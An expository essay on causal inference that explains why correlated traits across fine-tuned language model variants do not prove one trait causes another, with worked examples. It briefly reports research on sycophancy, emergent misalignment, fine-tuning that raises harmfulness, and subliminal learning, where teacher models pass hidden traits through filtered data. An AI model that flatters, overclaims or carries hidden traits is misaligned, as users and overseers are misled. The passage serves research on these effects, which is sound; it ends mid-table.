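# Why correlated traits across fine-tuned language models do not show that one trait causes another

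## The inference from correlated traits to trait spillover

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training for a language model that already works. A language model consists of billions of numerical weights, and a saved copy of those weights is a checkpoint. The checkpoint from which a fine-tuning run starts is that run's base model, whether or not it had already learned to follow instructions, and the resulting model is a variant. Developers produce many variants, to specialise a model, change its manner or make its behaviour safer. Researchers who test many variants side by side often find that certain behavioural tendencies go together. For example, the variants that flatter users most may also exaggerate their own abilities most. This correlation alone does not support the inference that teaching a model to flatter will make it exaggerate, because several other causal arrangements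 would produce the same pattern in the scores.

### Variants and trait scores

Developers fine-tune in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply prompts with the responses they want, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes the highly rewarded kinds of response more probable. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used both methods on the same traits. Each supervised run used 50 example responses that displayed one trait. The reinforcement-learning runs used no example responses. At each step, the model wrote eight responses to each of ten prompts, and a second language model set the reward by rating how strongly each response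 displayed the trait. A run's training recipe is its method and settings, excluding the content of its data.

A trait is a behavioural tendency that researchers measure as a score over a fixed set of test prompts. Hunter and colleagues wrote at least 100 test questions per trait. A language model judge rated the responses from 0 to 100. The trait score was the average rating, after a rescaling that stretches differences near both ends of the scale.

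The prompts used to measure a trait partly define it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy, the habit of giving way to a user who is wrong, in 13 checkpoints, from pretrained models through supervised fine-tuning to released models. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every later checkpoint. The two sets of prompts therefore measured traits that emerged at different stages of training, although both are called sycophancy.

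To say how closely two traits go together, researchers compute a correlation coefficient. Pearson's version, written r, takes each variant's distance from the average on trait A and on trait B, multiplies the two distances, adds up the products over all variants, and divides by a factor that keeps the result between −1 and +1:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Suppose five variants score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 for flattery and, in the same order, 15, 30, 25, 45 and 35 for overclaiming. The products add up to 550, the divisor is about 707, and r is 0.78. Spearman's coefficient, written ρ, applies the same formula to the variants' ranks, which gives 0.80 here. A value near 0 means that the two traits have little or no straight-line relationship, though they may be related in some other way.

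Trait covariation is a statistical association of this kind between two trait scores across a set of variants. Trait spillover is a causal effect in which training a model towards trait A changes its trait B. Statisticians also use "spillover" for the effect of one unit's treatment on another unit, as when a vaccinated child protects an unvaccinated neighbour, but trait spillover happens inside a single model.

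### The argument, premise by premise

The argument from covariation to spillover mostly stays implicit. Written out, it runs like this:

1. Across many variants, those that score higher on trait A tend to score higher on trait B.
2. The variants came out of separate training runs.
3. Therefore, training a model towards A raises its B.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) come close to inferring trait spillover from correlated traits. They tested 24 released models from nine developers on 37 behaviours, such as honesty under pressure and resistance to manipulation. Of the correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the average was 0.54. They suggested that if behaviours cohere in this way, training on one property "may transfer to others", but acknowledged as a limitation that developers who apply similar training to many objectives at once could have produced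 the same correlations.

The argument is persuasive mainly because of its second premise, that the runs were separate. If they were, each variant looks like a fresh trial, and a pattern that recurs across many trials may not be an accident. But separateness means only that no run affected another. The runs may still have had causes in common, and they usually did, since teams use the same public datasets and training scripts and the same few base models.

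In a hypothetical set of 200 variants, half come from teams that used a popular set of chat transcripts in which the assistant both flatters and boasts. The transcripts add 30 points to a variant's flattery score and 20 to its overclaiming score. All other variation in the two scores is unrelated noise, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each. Flattery has no effect on overclaiming. The covariance of the two scores is 30 × 20 × ¼ = 150, their variances are 325 and 200, and the expected correlation is 150/√(325 × 200), or 0.59. Adding another 2,000 variants would make the estimate of the correlation more precise but would not help identify its cause.

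The conclusion of the argument may be true all the same. Training effects do cross from one behaviour to another: fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave across unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment, which Hunter and colleagues count among the surprises that prompted their study. The trouble lies in the step from the premises to the conclusion, because five other explanations fit the premises as well:

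- A common cause, such as a dataset, raises both traits without either affecting the other.
- A selection filter, meaning any rule that decides which variants, runs or responses enter the analysis, creates an association that is missing from the full population.
- Causation runs the other way, from B to A.
- One AI judge scores both traits, and its errors push the two scores in the same direction.
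- The correlation arose by chance in the variants that someone happened to test.

### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram makes such explanations easier to tell apart. Each letter stands for a variable, and an arrow from one letter to another means that the first directly influences the second. A missing arrow means that there is no direct influence, which is often a stronger claim than that there is some.

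**A → B**

In this case, flattery itself causes overclaiming. The two traits correlate, and a developer who makes a model more flattering by any means also makes it overclaim more.

**A ← U → B**

U is a common cause, or confounder, of the two traits. In the made-up case, U is the chat transcripts. The traits correlate just as they do in the first diagram, but if a developer increases flattery without changing U, overclaiming does not change.

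**A → S ← B**

Suppose a website lists only fine-tuned variants that are very flattering or very boastful, and the two traits are unrelated among all variants. Whether a variant is listed is then a collider, a variable with arrows from both traits pointing into it in a causal diagram. A listed variant with little flattery must be very boastful, so anyone who studies only the listed variants will find a negative correlation even though there is no causal link between the traits. Other selection rules can produce positive correlations.

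A correlation of 0.59 is compatible with all three diagrams. Choosing between them requires knowing how the variants were made and how they ended up in the sample, and the coefficient doesn't provide that information.

### One judge, two scores

Researchers observe a trait only through a score, which reflects both the model's behaviour and the judge's error. When the same judge scores two traits, its errors can correlate even if the behaviours do not.

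A judge that marks every variant 20 points too low leaves r unchanged, because r depends only on distances from the average. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale of 1,000 points. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, yet every judge's correlation with the human marks fell between 0.47 and 0.56. But an error that varies from one variant to the next and affects both traits alike can make unrelated traits appear correlated. If two truly unrelated traits each have a standard deviation of 10 points across variants, and the judge adds a shared error with a standard deviation of 5, the scores will correlate at 25/125, or 0.20.

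One source of shared error is halo, in which a general impression of a text affects the marks for separate criteria. A likeable essay, for example, gets good marks for both grammar and argument. Sunkavalli found halo in the sub-scores that a judge gives in a single call. Asking for each criterion in a separate call roughly halved it, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 across six of the cheaper judges. People show halo too, and the study found no credible evidence that the AI judges were worse than trained human graders.

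Surface features of responses can also make trait scores correlate. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work finding that judges' verdicts shift with length, format and register. If one training run makes a variant's responses longer, and the judge gives longer responses higher marks for flattery and for overclaiming, both scores rise together. How much this matters depends on the trait. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) found that verbosity ratings from a panel of three judges correlated with word count at r = 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. The same judges' ratings of responsiveness, a trait close to helpfulness, were only weakly related to length and formatting.

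The judge's settings can also be a common cause. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical model outputs with different judges and different rules for setting the threshold, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A team that scores its older variants with one version of a judge and its newer variants with the next may shift the scores for both traits at once in half of its sample.

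A second judge is a partial safeguard. Hunter and colleagues re-scored 1,200 responses with a model from another company, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.92, so their results are unlikely to depend on one judge's quirks. But as Contreras points out, agreement between judges does not rule out a bias they share.

Chance is the simplest rival explanation, and it is easy to underrate in a sample of a couple of dozen models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, found a correlation of −0.45 between models' general capability and their results on a misalignment test in an original set of 21 models. The correlation was +0.07 in 19 new models and −0.16 in the two sets combined. The newer models may differ in kind from the older ones, but luck could account for much of the gap. If there were no true association, about 5% of samples of 21 models would still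 give a correlation above 0.43 or below −0.43. Chance correlations also become more likely as more traits are compared. Twenty-four traits make 276 pairs, and about 14 of those would pass a 5% significance threshold even if all the traits were unrelated.

Chance, unlike the other explanations, can be checked with a standard statistical test. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests and found a weak average correlation of 0.107. They shuffled the scores among the models 10,000 times, and in 95% of the shuffles the average fell between −0.019 and 0.029. The correlation in that set of models is therefore probably not due to chance, but a common cause would produce the same result.

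### Prediction and intervention

A correlation can be useful without a causal explanation. Jagadeesh and colleagues used the pattern shared by the other tests to predict how the models would rank on a test they had left out. The predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.288 on average, well above what shuffled scores gave. Petrova and Burden proposed that evaluators might save money by measuring a few well-chosen behaviours as stand-ins for the rest. This would only require the correlations to persist in the next batch of models. They also suggested that training might transfer from one behaviour to another, which would require a causal effect. Jagadeesh and colleagues treated their own correlations as a reason to look for such an effect, and trained a model and a matched comparison model to test for it.

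In the example of the made-up transcripts, each extra point of flattery across the 200 variants goes with 0.46 extra points of overclaiming, so someone who knows only a variant's flattery score can make a fair guess at its overclaiming score. Suppose a developer takes a variant that never saw the transcripts and uses different data to raise its flattery from 20 to 50. Overclaiming does not rise at all, although the slope predicts a rise of about 14 points. Likewise, a developer who trains the flattery out of a variant that did see the transcripts, hoping to reduce its overclaiming too, ends up with a model that overclaims as much as before. The slope gives good predictions only while the transcripts are what make variants differ, and the developer's training makes them differ for another reason.

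Correlation is also symmetric, but training towards trait A need not affect B as much as training towards B affects A. Hunter and colleagues measured effects in both directions and checked how well the effect in one direction predicted the effect in the other. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.56 in reinforcement learning but only 0.18 in supervised fine-tuning. For instance, training models to be spiteful changed their reasoning style far more than training on reasoning style changed their spitefulness.

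## What it means for fine-tuning to cause a change in a trait

A fine-tuning run raised a model's overclaiming if the model's overclaiming score after that run is higher than the score it would have had after a different run. Usually nobody carried out the different run, so the second score is unknown. Statisticians call both scores potential outcomes and define the causal effect as the difference between them.

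### Potential outcomes

The idea began in farming research. In *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, a translation of a 1923 article, Splawa-Neyman (1990) considered a field of equal plots where a researcher wants to compare crop varieties. Each plot has a potential yield for each variety but can grow only one. Splawa-Neyman pictured an urn for each variety, containing one ball per plot, labeled with that plot's potential yield. When the researcher draws a ball from one urn, the balls for the same plot disappear from the others.

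In *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, Rubin (1974) extended this kind of reasoning to studies in which nobody assigns treatments at random. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) set out a simple general version with units, a treatment, a control and an outcome.

In fine-tuning, the unit is a base model together with a training seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. The treatment is a dataset and a training recipe. The control is whatever run the researcher compares it with, for example the same recipe applied to neutral data. The outcome is the score on trait B after the run. For unit i, Yᵢ(1) is the score after the treatment run and Yᵢ(0) is the score after the control run. The individual effect is

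τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

If a base model would score 34 for overclaiming after training on flattering data and 29 after training on neutral data, the individual effect of the flattering data relative to the neutral data is 5 points. If the same base model scores 25 with no further training, the effect relative to no further training is 9 points. Both figures are correct because they use different controls. Holland thought that general discussions of causation paid too little attention to how an effect depends on the comparison.

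Machine-learning researchers use the same definition. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) applies it to an entire training stage, which either happens or does not. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) applies it to any change in how a model is trained, such as adding a data source.

### Individual and average effects

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the standard one. Researchers therefore mostly estimate the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over all units in a population. *Causal inference on human behaviour* (Bailey, Jung and colleagues, 2024) also defines conditional effects, which are averages over part of a population. In fine-tuning, that part might be all the base models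 from one developer.

A dataset can change every model and still have an average effect of zero, for example if it raises overclaiming by 10 points in half of the base models and lowers it by 10 in the other half. Holland describes a 1935 dispute between the statisticians Splawa-Neyman and Ronald Fisher about what "no effect" should mean. When Fisher tested whether a treatment had no effect, he meant no effect on any plot of land. Splawa-Neyman meant no effect on average, and thought that differences on single plots were then "uninteresting and academic". A developer releasing one model would agree with Fisher, because they need to know the effect on that model.

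### Effect and prior difference

Anyone with a collection of finished variants can subtract the average score of the untreated ones from the average score of the treated ones. Let D = 1 for a treated variant and D = 0 for an untreated one. The observed difference is

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0]

A treated variant's score is its Y(1), and an untreated variant's score is its Y(0), so the difference equals

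E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]

Now subtract and add E[Y(0) | D = 1], the average score that the treated variants would have had after the control run. This gives

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + {E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]}

The first term on the right is the average effect on the treated variants. The term in braces is the prior difference, the gap that would separate the two groups even if both had gone through the control run. Holland derived the same equation for the special case in which a treatment affects every unit equally.

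In an invented example, 100 variants trained on flattering product reviews average 30 for overclaiming, and 100 variants trained on neutral reviews average 12.

| | Average after flattering reviews, Y(1) | Average after neutral reviews, Y(0) |
|---|---|---|
| Treated variants | 30 (observed) | 26 (not observed) |
| Untreated variants | not observed | 12 (observed) |

The observed gap is 18 points. The treated variants would have averaged 26 after the neutral reviews, so the flattering reviews account for only 4 of those points. The other 14 come from differences that already existed between the groups. The 26 cannot be worked out from the observed scores. If it were 12 instead, the whole gap would be an effect of the flattering reviews, and if it were 35, those reviews would have lowered overclaiming by 5 points.

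An ordinary imbalance in base models can produce a prior difference this large. Suppose that after neutral training, variants of base model P score 30 for overclaiming and variants of base model Q score 10. If 80 of the 100 treated variants and 10 of the 100 untreated ones come from P, the treated group would average 26 and the untreated group 12, even without any flattering reviews.

The average effect on the treated variants may also differ from the average effect on the untreated ones. If the flattering reviews add 5 points to P's variants and nothing to Q's, the effect averages 4 points among the treated variants, as before. It would have averaged 0.5 points among the untreated variants, and the average over all 200 is 2.25 points.

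Many correlations between traits combine prior differences and effects in the same way. The flattering reviews presumably made the treated variants more flattering, and those variants also score 18 points higher on overclaiming, so the two traits are correlated across the 200 variants. Of those 18 points, 14 are a prior difference and 4 are an effect of the reviews, but every point strengthens the correlation equally.

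### What random assignment secures

The prior difference is zero if the two groups would have had the same average score after the control run. Statisticians call groups exchangeable when swapping them before treatment would not change the expected result. Groups tend not to be exchangeable when people choose a dataset for reasons related to the model. For instance, a company building a companion chatbot may choose both flattering data and a base model that already produces self-praise.

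Random assignment makes the groups exchangeable on average. Suppose a researcher takes the 200 units from the example, 90 of which involve base model P, and draws lots to decide which 100 get the flattering reviews. On average, each group would then have 45 units with P and would score 19 after neutral training. With the flattering reviews, the treated group should average 21.25, so the expected gap is 2.25, which is the average effect.

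The researcher doesn't have to know that P and Q differ, or even that the choice of base model matters, because the lots are unrelated to anything that was true of the units beforehand. Splawa-Neyman proved the corresponding result for the urns, which is that the expected difference between the sampled averages of two varieties equals the difference between their averages over the whole field. The proof doesn't require the yields to follow a bell curve.

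Any single draw can still leave the groups with different shares of P by chance. With 100 variants per group, these differences would typically put the estimate off by about 1.6 points. With 10 per group, the typical error would be about 5 points, more than twice the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

Rubin concluded that researchers should randomise whenever they can, but that using carefully controlled data without randomisation is often reasonable and necessary. Researchers cannot reassign the training data of variants that already exist. For such cases, Gelman (2019), in *Causal inference*, recommends starting from the experiment that the observational study stands in for. To study exercise and lung cancer, for example, a researcher would first describe a trial that assigns people to different amounts of exercise, and then ask how people who exercise a lot already differed from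 those who don't. For a collection of variants, the imagined trial would assign datasets at random. Describing that trial can be hard, because the researcher must specify exactly which dataset the treated variants would receive.

### A well-defined treatment

The derivation above assumed that a treated variant's score equals its Y(1). This consistency assumption requires "treated" to have a definite meaning, but "trained to be sycophantic" is ambiguous. It could mean fine-tuning on a dataset in which the assistant praises bad poems, fine-tuning on one in which it drops correct answers when the user objects, or reinforcement learning that rewards agreement with the user's politics.

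Suppose the praise data raise overclaiming by 12 points and the answer-dropping data leave it unchanged. If equal numbers of variants are trained on each dataset, the average effect of "training for sycophancy" is 6 points. If three quarters of the variants are trained on the praise data, the average is 9 points. Either figure would mislead a developer about to use just one of the datasets.

A treatment can also combine several changes, even when its details are fully known. In *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language agents, the second version of the training scenarios differed from the first in at least six ways, including the number of steps and the share of scenarios involving a repair, which fell from 55% to 40%. In the comparison with untuned baselines, the fine-tuned model stored each weight in about eight bits while the baselines used about four, so the scores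 reflected compression as well as training. With enough runs, a comparison like this can estimate the combined effect of all the changes. Attributing the effect to one change requires further runs that vary the changes separately, which the paper recommends.

A precise experiment can also measure a different effect from the one its readers care about. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* gives the example of a researcher who wants to know the effect of pre-training on private data but fine-tunes a model on that data instead. Similarly, a researcher studying traits might train a model to praise bad poems and report the result as the effect of "sycophancy".

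### No interference between variants

A variant's potential outcomes must also depend only on its own training. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference or, in their sense of the word, spillover. Bailey and colleagues give the example of comparing children to their siblings who had less schooling. If the children with more schooling teach their siblings, the comparison no longer shows what would have happened without the extra schooling.

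This assumption is safer for model variants than for schoolchildren, who talk to each other, but it can still fail. Suppose one team fine-tunes a variant on flattering text, and another team trains its own variant on that variant's output. The flattery can then reach a variant that counts as untreated. Scoring can also create interference. If a judge ranks the variants against each other, an untreated variant's rank depends on how the others behave, and therefore on how they were trained.

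### Training one checkpoint both ways

Unlike a plot of land, a checkpoint can be copied, so a developer can train one copy on the treatment data and the other on the control data, and score both. Holland described something similar in laboratories, where scientists prepare two samples so carefully that they can treat them as the same unit. He warned that careful preparation makes this assumption, which he called unit homogeneity, plausible but does not prove it. A program can prove that two copies of a checkpoint are identical by comparing the files bit by bit.

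Fine-tuning runs vary because training involves chance. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that the random seed sets the order of the training batches and the starting values of the parameters. To measure the resulting variation, the study fine-tuned models on the same data with three seeds. It notes that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

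Giving both copies the same seed does not remove this noise, because the seed sets the order of the flattering examples in one run and of different examples in the control run. Even two runs with the same data and seed can differ slightly, depending on the hardware and software.

The noise can be large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models for each pairing of a base model with a dataset, changing only the seed, and scored how harmful their responses to unsafe requests were. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained on Dolly, a public set of everyday instructions, scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap came from randomness in how the models generated their responses. Fine-tuning still raised harmfulness substantially in every case, so noise of this size obscures small effects more than large ones.

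Averaging over repeated runs makes an effect of fine-tuning easier to detect. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between one treated run and one control run has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, which is too large to detect a 4-point effect reliably. With five runs on each side, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 3 × √(2/5), or about 1.9 points.

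The formula for the uncertainty of a field trial includes the correlation between two varieties' yields on the same plot. No trial can measure this correlation because no plot grows both varieties, so Splawa-Neyman advised setting it to 1, which may overstate the uncertainty. Base models can be copied, so a researcher who trains copies of several base models both ways can estimate the corresponding correlation between their scores. More usefully, the researcher can compare scores within each base model, which would remove the 20-point gap between P and Q from the comparison in the earlier example.

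Causal inference about language models is fairly easy when the question is narrow, because researchers can copy the model and so need less care than in fields where subjects can't be copied. A few runs in each condition will show very well what a particular dataset and recipe did to a particular checkpoint.

In practice, a collection of public variants seldom includes, for each one, a second copy trained on control data with the same recipe. Outside researchers often lack the starting checkpoint, the data or the money to make one. The base model's score is not a substitute for this copy's score, because a researcher who compared a variant only with its base model could mistake an effect of fine-tuning in general for an effect of the particular data. For example, training on Dolly made models more harmful, although Dolly is not a collection of harmful responses.

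An answer for one checkpoint may also be wrong for another. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* treats this as a question of external validity, meaning how much an effect found under one set of training conditions differs under another, such as a larger scale. The flattering reviews add 5 points to overclaiming in base model P but none in Q, so someone who copied only one of these models would get an answer that is right for that model and wrong for the other.

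### Correlation, dataset effect and trait effect

The two copies differ in their training data, so comparing them shows what effects the data had, but not whether the data changed overclaiming by changing flattery. In the earlier example, the chat transcripts raised each trait separately, so the change in overclaiming did not come through flattery.

The correlation between A and B depends on the mix of variants in the collection as well as on cause and effect. In the transcript example, half the variants were trained on the transcripts, and the correlation is 0.59. If only a tenth had been, the correlation would drop to 0.34, even though the transcripts would affect each variant exactly as before.

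The dataset effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0), where the treatment is a specified dataset and recipe and the outcome is trait B. It is 20 points for the transcripts and zero for the other data in that example, which raised only flattery. Randomised experiments and copied checkpoints estimate dataset effects.

The trait effect is how much B would change if A changed and everything else stayed the same, apart from what A itself affects. It is zero in the transcript example. It is also the hardest quantity to define, because developers can't directly add 30 points of flattery to a model. They have to use data, rewards or some other change to the weights, and any of these may also affect B in ways that don't involve A.

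Holland would have objected to calling a trait a cause, because he held that a cause must be something an experimenter could, at least in principle, apply to a unit or withhold from it. By this definition, coaching can cause a student to do well in an exam, but being a woman cannot, because it is an attribute of the student. To say that women did better is only to describe an association. Holland quotes the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who called it "epistemological nonsense" to say that one trait of an individual causes another.

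That is too strict for language models, whose traits developers change all the time. Flattery in a model is more like smoking, another of Holland's examples. Fisher argued that smoking might merely indicate genetic differences that also affect the risk of lung cancer. Others replied that people can smoke more or less, and that those who stopped had lower rates of the disease. A developer can likewise increase or reduce a model's flattery. Still, Holland's rule shows that the statement "flattery causes overclaiming" is incomplete without an account of how somebody would change the flattery.

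Trait spillover is a claim about dataset effects. In the transcript example, it is false as a claim about flattery training in general, because only one of the two datasets raises overclaiming along with flattery. A trait effect of flattery on overclaiming would support the general claim much better, because any training that increased flattery would then tend to increase overclaiming too, unless something else in the data counteracted it.

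## Shared training data and shared recipes as common causes

When two traits correlate because of a common cause, that cause is often a dataset, the model that generated it, or the training settings.

### A linear example

Let A be a variant's flattery score, B its overclaiming score, and U the amount of flattering, boastful chat in its training data, all in standard deviations from the average. Suppose that

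A = 0.8U + 0.6e

B = 0.8U + 0.6e′

Here e and e′ stand for everything else that affects each trait. U, e and e′ are independent of one another, and each has variance 1. A does not appear in the equation for B, so flattery has no effect on overclaiming.

A and B each have variance 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The two equations have only U in common, so the covariance of A and B is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Since both variances are 1, the correlation is also 0.64.

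Among variants with the same U, say U = 1, flattery is 0.8 + 0.6e and overclaiming is 0.8 + 0.6e′. Only e and e′ vary, and they are independent, so the correlation is zero. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this "screening off". His definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, concerns events that either happen or don't. Suppose that 80% of the variants trained on a certain dataset flatter and 80% overclaim, that both figures are 20% for all other variants, and that the two traits are independent within each group. If half of the variants were trained on the dataset, 34% of all variants do both, compared with 25% (50% × 50%) if the two traits were uncorrelated. According to the same article, two events are always correlated when a common cause makes both more likely and screens them off from each other.

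If a developer sets A to 2 without changing U, the first equation no longer applies but the second still does, so B still averages 0. A researcher who instead finds a variant that already has A = 2 should expect its B to be about 1.28, because high flattery is a sign of high U. Such variants have an average U of 1.6, and 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28.

Suppose instead that flattery does cause overclaiming, with B = 0.64A + 0.77e′. The correlation is again 0.64, and if all the terms follow bell curves, the scatter plot of A against B has the same shape as before. But setting A to 2 would now raise the average B to 1.28.

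In the common-cause version, the correlation is the product of U's two coefficients, so moderate influences produce weak correlations. Two coefficients of 0.5, for example, give a correlation of 0.25. Several common causes can together produce a stronger one. If a dataset and a learning rate vary independently, and each affects both traits with a coefficient of 0.5, the correlation is 0.5. If every variant had the same U, the correlation would disappear, even though U would still affect both traits.

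### Datasets that affect several behaviours

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several odd behaviours of Tülu 3 to its fine-tuning data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built Tülu 3 from Llama 3.1 and published all of Tülu 3's training data. One dataset, coconot, has about 11,000 prompts meant to make the model less sycophantic and more willing to reject false premises. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the responses deny the claim. After training, the model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

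In a collection of variants where only some had trained on coconot, the less sycophantic ones would probably reject more true facts, but this correlation would not show that reducing sycophancy makes a model contrary. To find the cause, Murray and colleagues retrained models on altered data. The models denied fewer true facts when the data had fewer false-invention examples, or when it included added examples that confirm true inventions. In every case, they still rejected over 90% of false claims, so a model can reject false claims without denying true ones. Leaving out the rest of coconot also reduced the wrong denials, which suggests that a broader tendency to contradict users played some part.

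A common cause can be a tiny part of the training data. Only 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training prompts are about its identity, but they were enough to make it sometimes attribute other companies' models to Ai2.

Training can also tie a behaviour to the format of a prompt. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. In the same dataset, 65% of the responses use a programming library that Tülu 3 cannot run, so the model sometimes invents the library's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary maths questions without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and got fewer answers right. They also restyled 1,500 logic questions to look like the data-extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter and its accuracy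 fell by 14%, while another developer's model barely changed.

Researchers often write the test prompts for many traits in one style. If that style happens to trigger a habit that models learned from a particular dataset, the scores of variants trained on that dataset will shift on several traits at once.

### Hidden features of a dataset

Fine-tuning can also transfer properties not usually considered content, such as response length or label balance. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of one small Llama model, each on a different dataset, and tested every copy on ten tasks, including maths, coding and judging the tone of reviews.

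One dataset contained reviews from the online shop Flipkart, about 81% of them positive. Krishna and colleagues made a second version in which half the reviews were negative. The original model judged film reviews correctly 51% of the time, which is close to guessing. Training on the mostly positive Flipkart reviews raised this to 77%, but training on the rebalanced version raised it to only 58%. The task and the type of text were the same, so the mix of labels probably accounts for most of the difference. They also report that rebalancing improved the detection of toxic text. That result is less certain, because they give the accuracy without rebalancing as 39.10% in one table and 49.10% in another. With the higher figure, the improvement is only about one point.

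They suggest that response length also explains why, surprisingly, training on code improved the model's score on school maths problems by 9.4 points, and training on arithmetic by only 3.6. The code responses were closer in length to the maths solutions. This is plausible, but the two datasets differ in many other ways too.

Krishna and colleagues then used principal component analysis, a method that summarises a table of correlated scores with a few underlying dimensions. Four dimensions accounted for about 75% of the variation, which they named reasoning, sentiment, language understanding and arithmetic. The reasoning dimension grouped the Flipkart reviews with maths and code. The method uses only correlations, in this case among 11 models, so it would produce the same dimensions whether the scores moved together because of an ability inside the models or because of the datasets that someone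 chose for them. The same ambiguity would apply to a dimension that trait researchers might be tempted to call "honesty".

### Teacher models

Developers often train a language model on responses written by another model, called the teacher. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), most new open fine-tuning datasets are reworked from existing data or generated by stronger teacher models, and data written from scratch are scarce. If a popular teacher both flatters and boasts in its responses, the variants trained on many of them may acquire both habits.

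Deleting the flattering and boastful responses may not prevent this. A student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect known as subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues showed that a teacher with a preference for a particular animal could pass it on through data filtered to remove any mention of the animal. They found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights. According to their theory, when a student shares the teacher's starting weights, learning to imitate the teacher's output moves the student's weights in a direction that also brings it closer to the teacher in other respects.

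Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied how much the student and teacher need to have in common. They mainly used Pythia-160M, a small open model, and sister models that differ from it in their starting weights, the order of their original training data, or both. They trained teachers to prefer an animal, had them write sequences of numbers, and trained students on the filtered sequences. Control students trained on numbers from the unaltered base model. They scored each student by the probability that it would name the animal when asked for its favourite. They repeated this with many training settings and counted the students that scored above every control.

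| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base model therefore makes the effect much stronger, but the effect also occurs without one. In another model family, OLMo, the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points when both the starting weights and the training text differed.

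Tang and colleagues also tried a form of training in which the student writes text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. When they varied only the starting weights and training data of small Pythia models, pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage. How much a shared base model matters thus depends on how the student learns from the teacher.

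In the number experiments, part of the signal was how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the base model's sequences with random draws that matched the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Checking the data for mentions of animals would not reveal this signal.

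Tang and colleagues studied preferences for animals, trees and colours one at a time, mostly in very small models, so their experiments do not show that a teacher passes on flattery and overclaiming together. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. Still, the results mean that a researcher cannot rule out a teacher as a common cause by checking that its responses look neutral. The teacher's influence would also vary between variants, as a common cause must, because students that share the teacher's base model would usually absorb more from its text than others.

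### Training recipes

Variants trained on identical data can also differ on several traits at once. The learning rate controls how far each update moves a model's weights, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each update. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on the same tool-use examples with two recipes, one with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, and the other with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 64. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three seeds.

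| Test | Before fine-tuning | Lower rate, smaller batches | Higher rate, larger batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (the new task) | 41.2 | 66.3 | 67.4 |
| Following instructions | 73.3 | 69.9 | 40.1 |
| Writing code | 64.0 | 61.2 | 47.4 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | 47.9 | 45.7 | 36.1 |
| General knowledge | 71.8 | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 71.0 | 71.8 | 73.3 |

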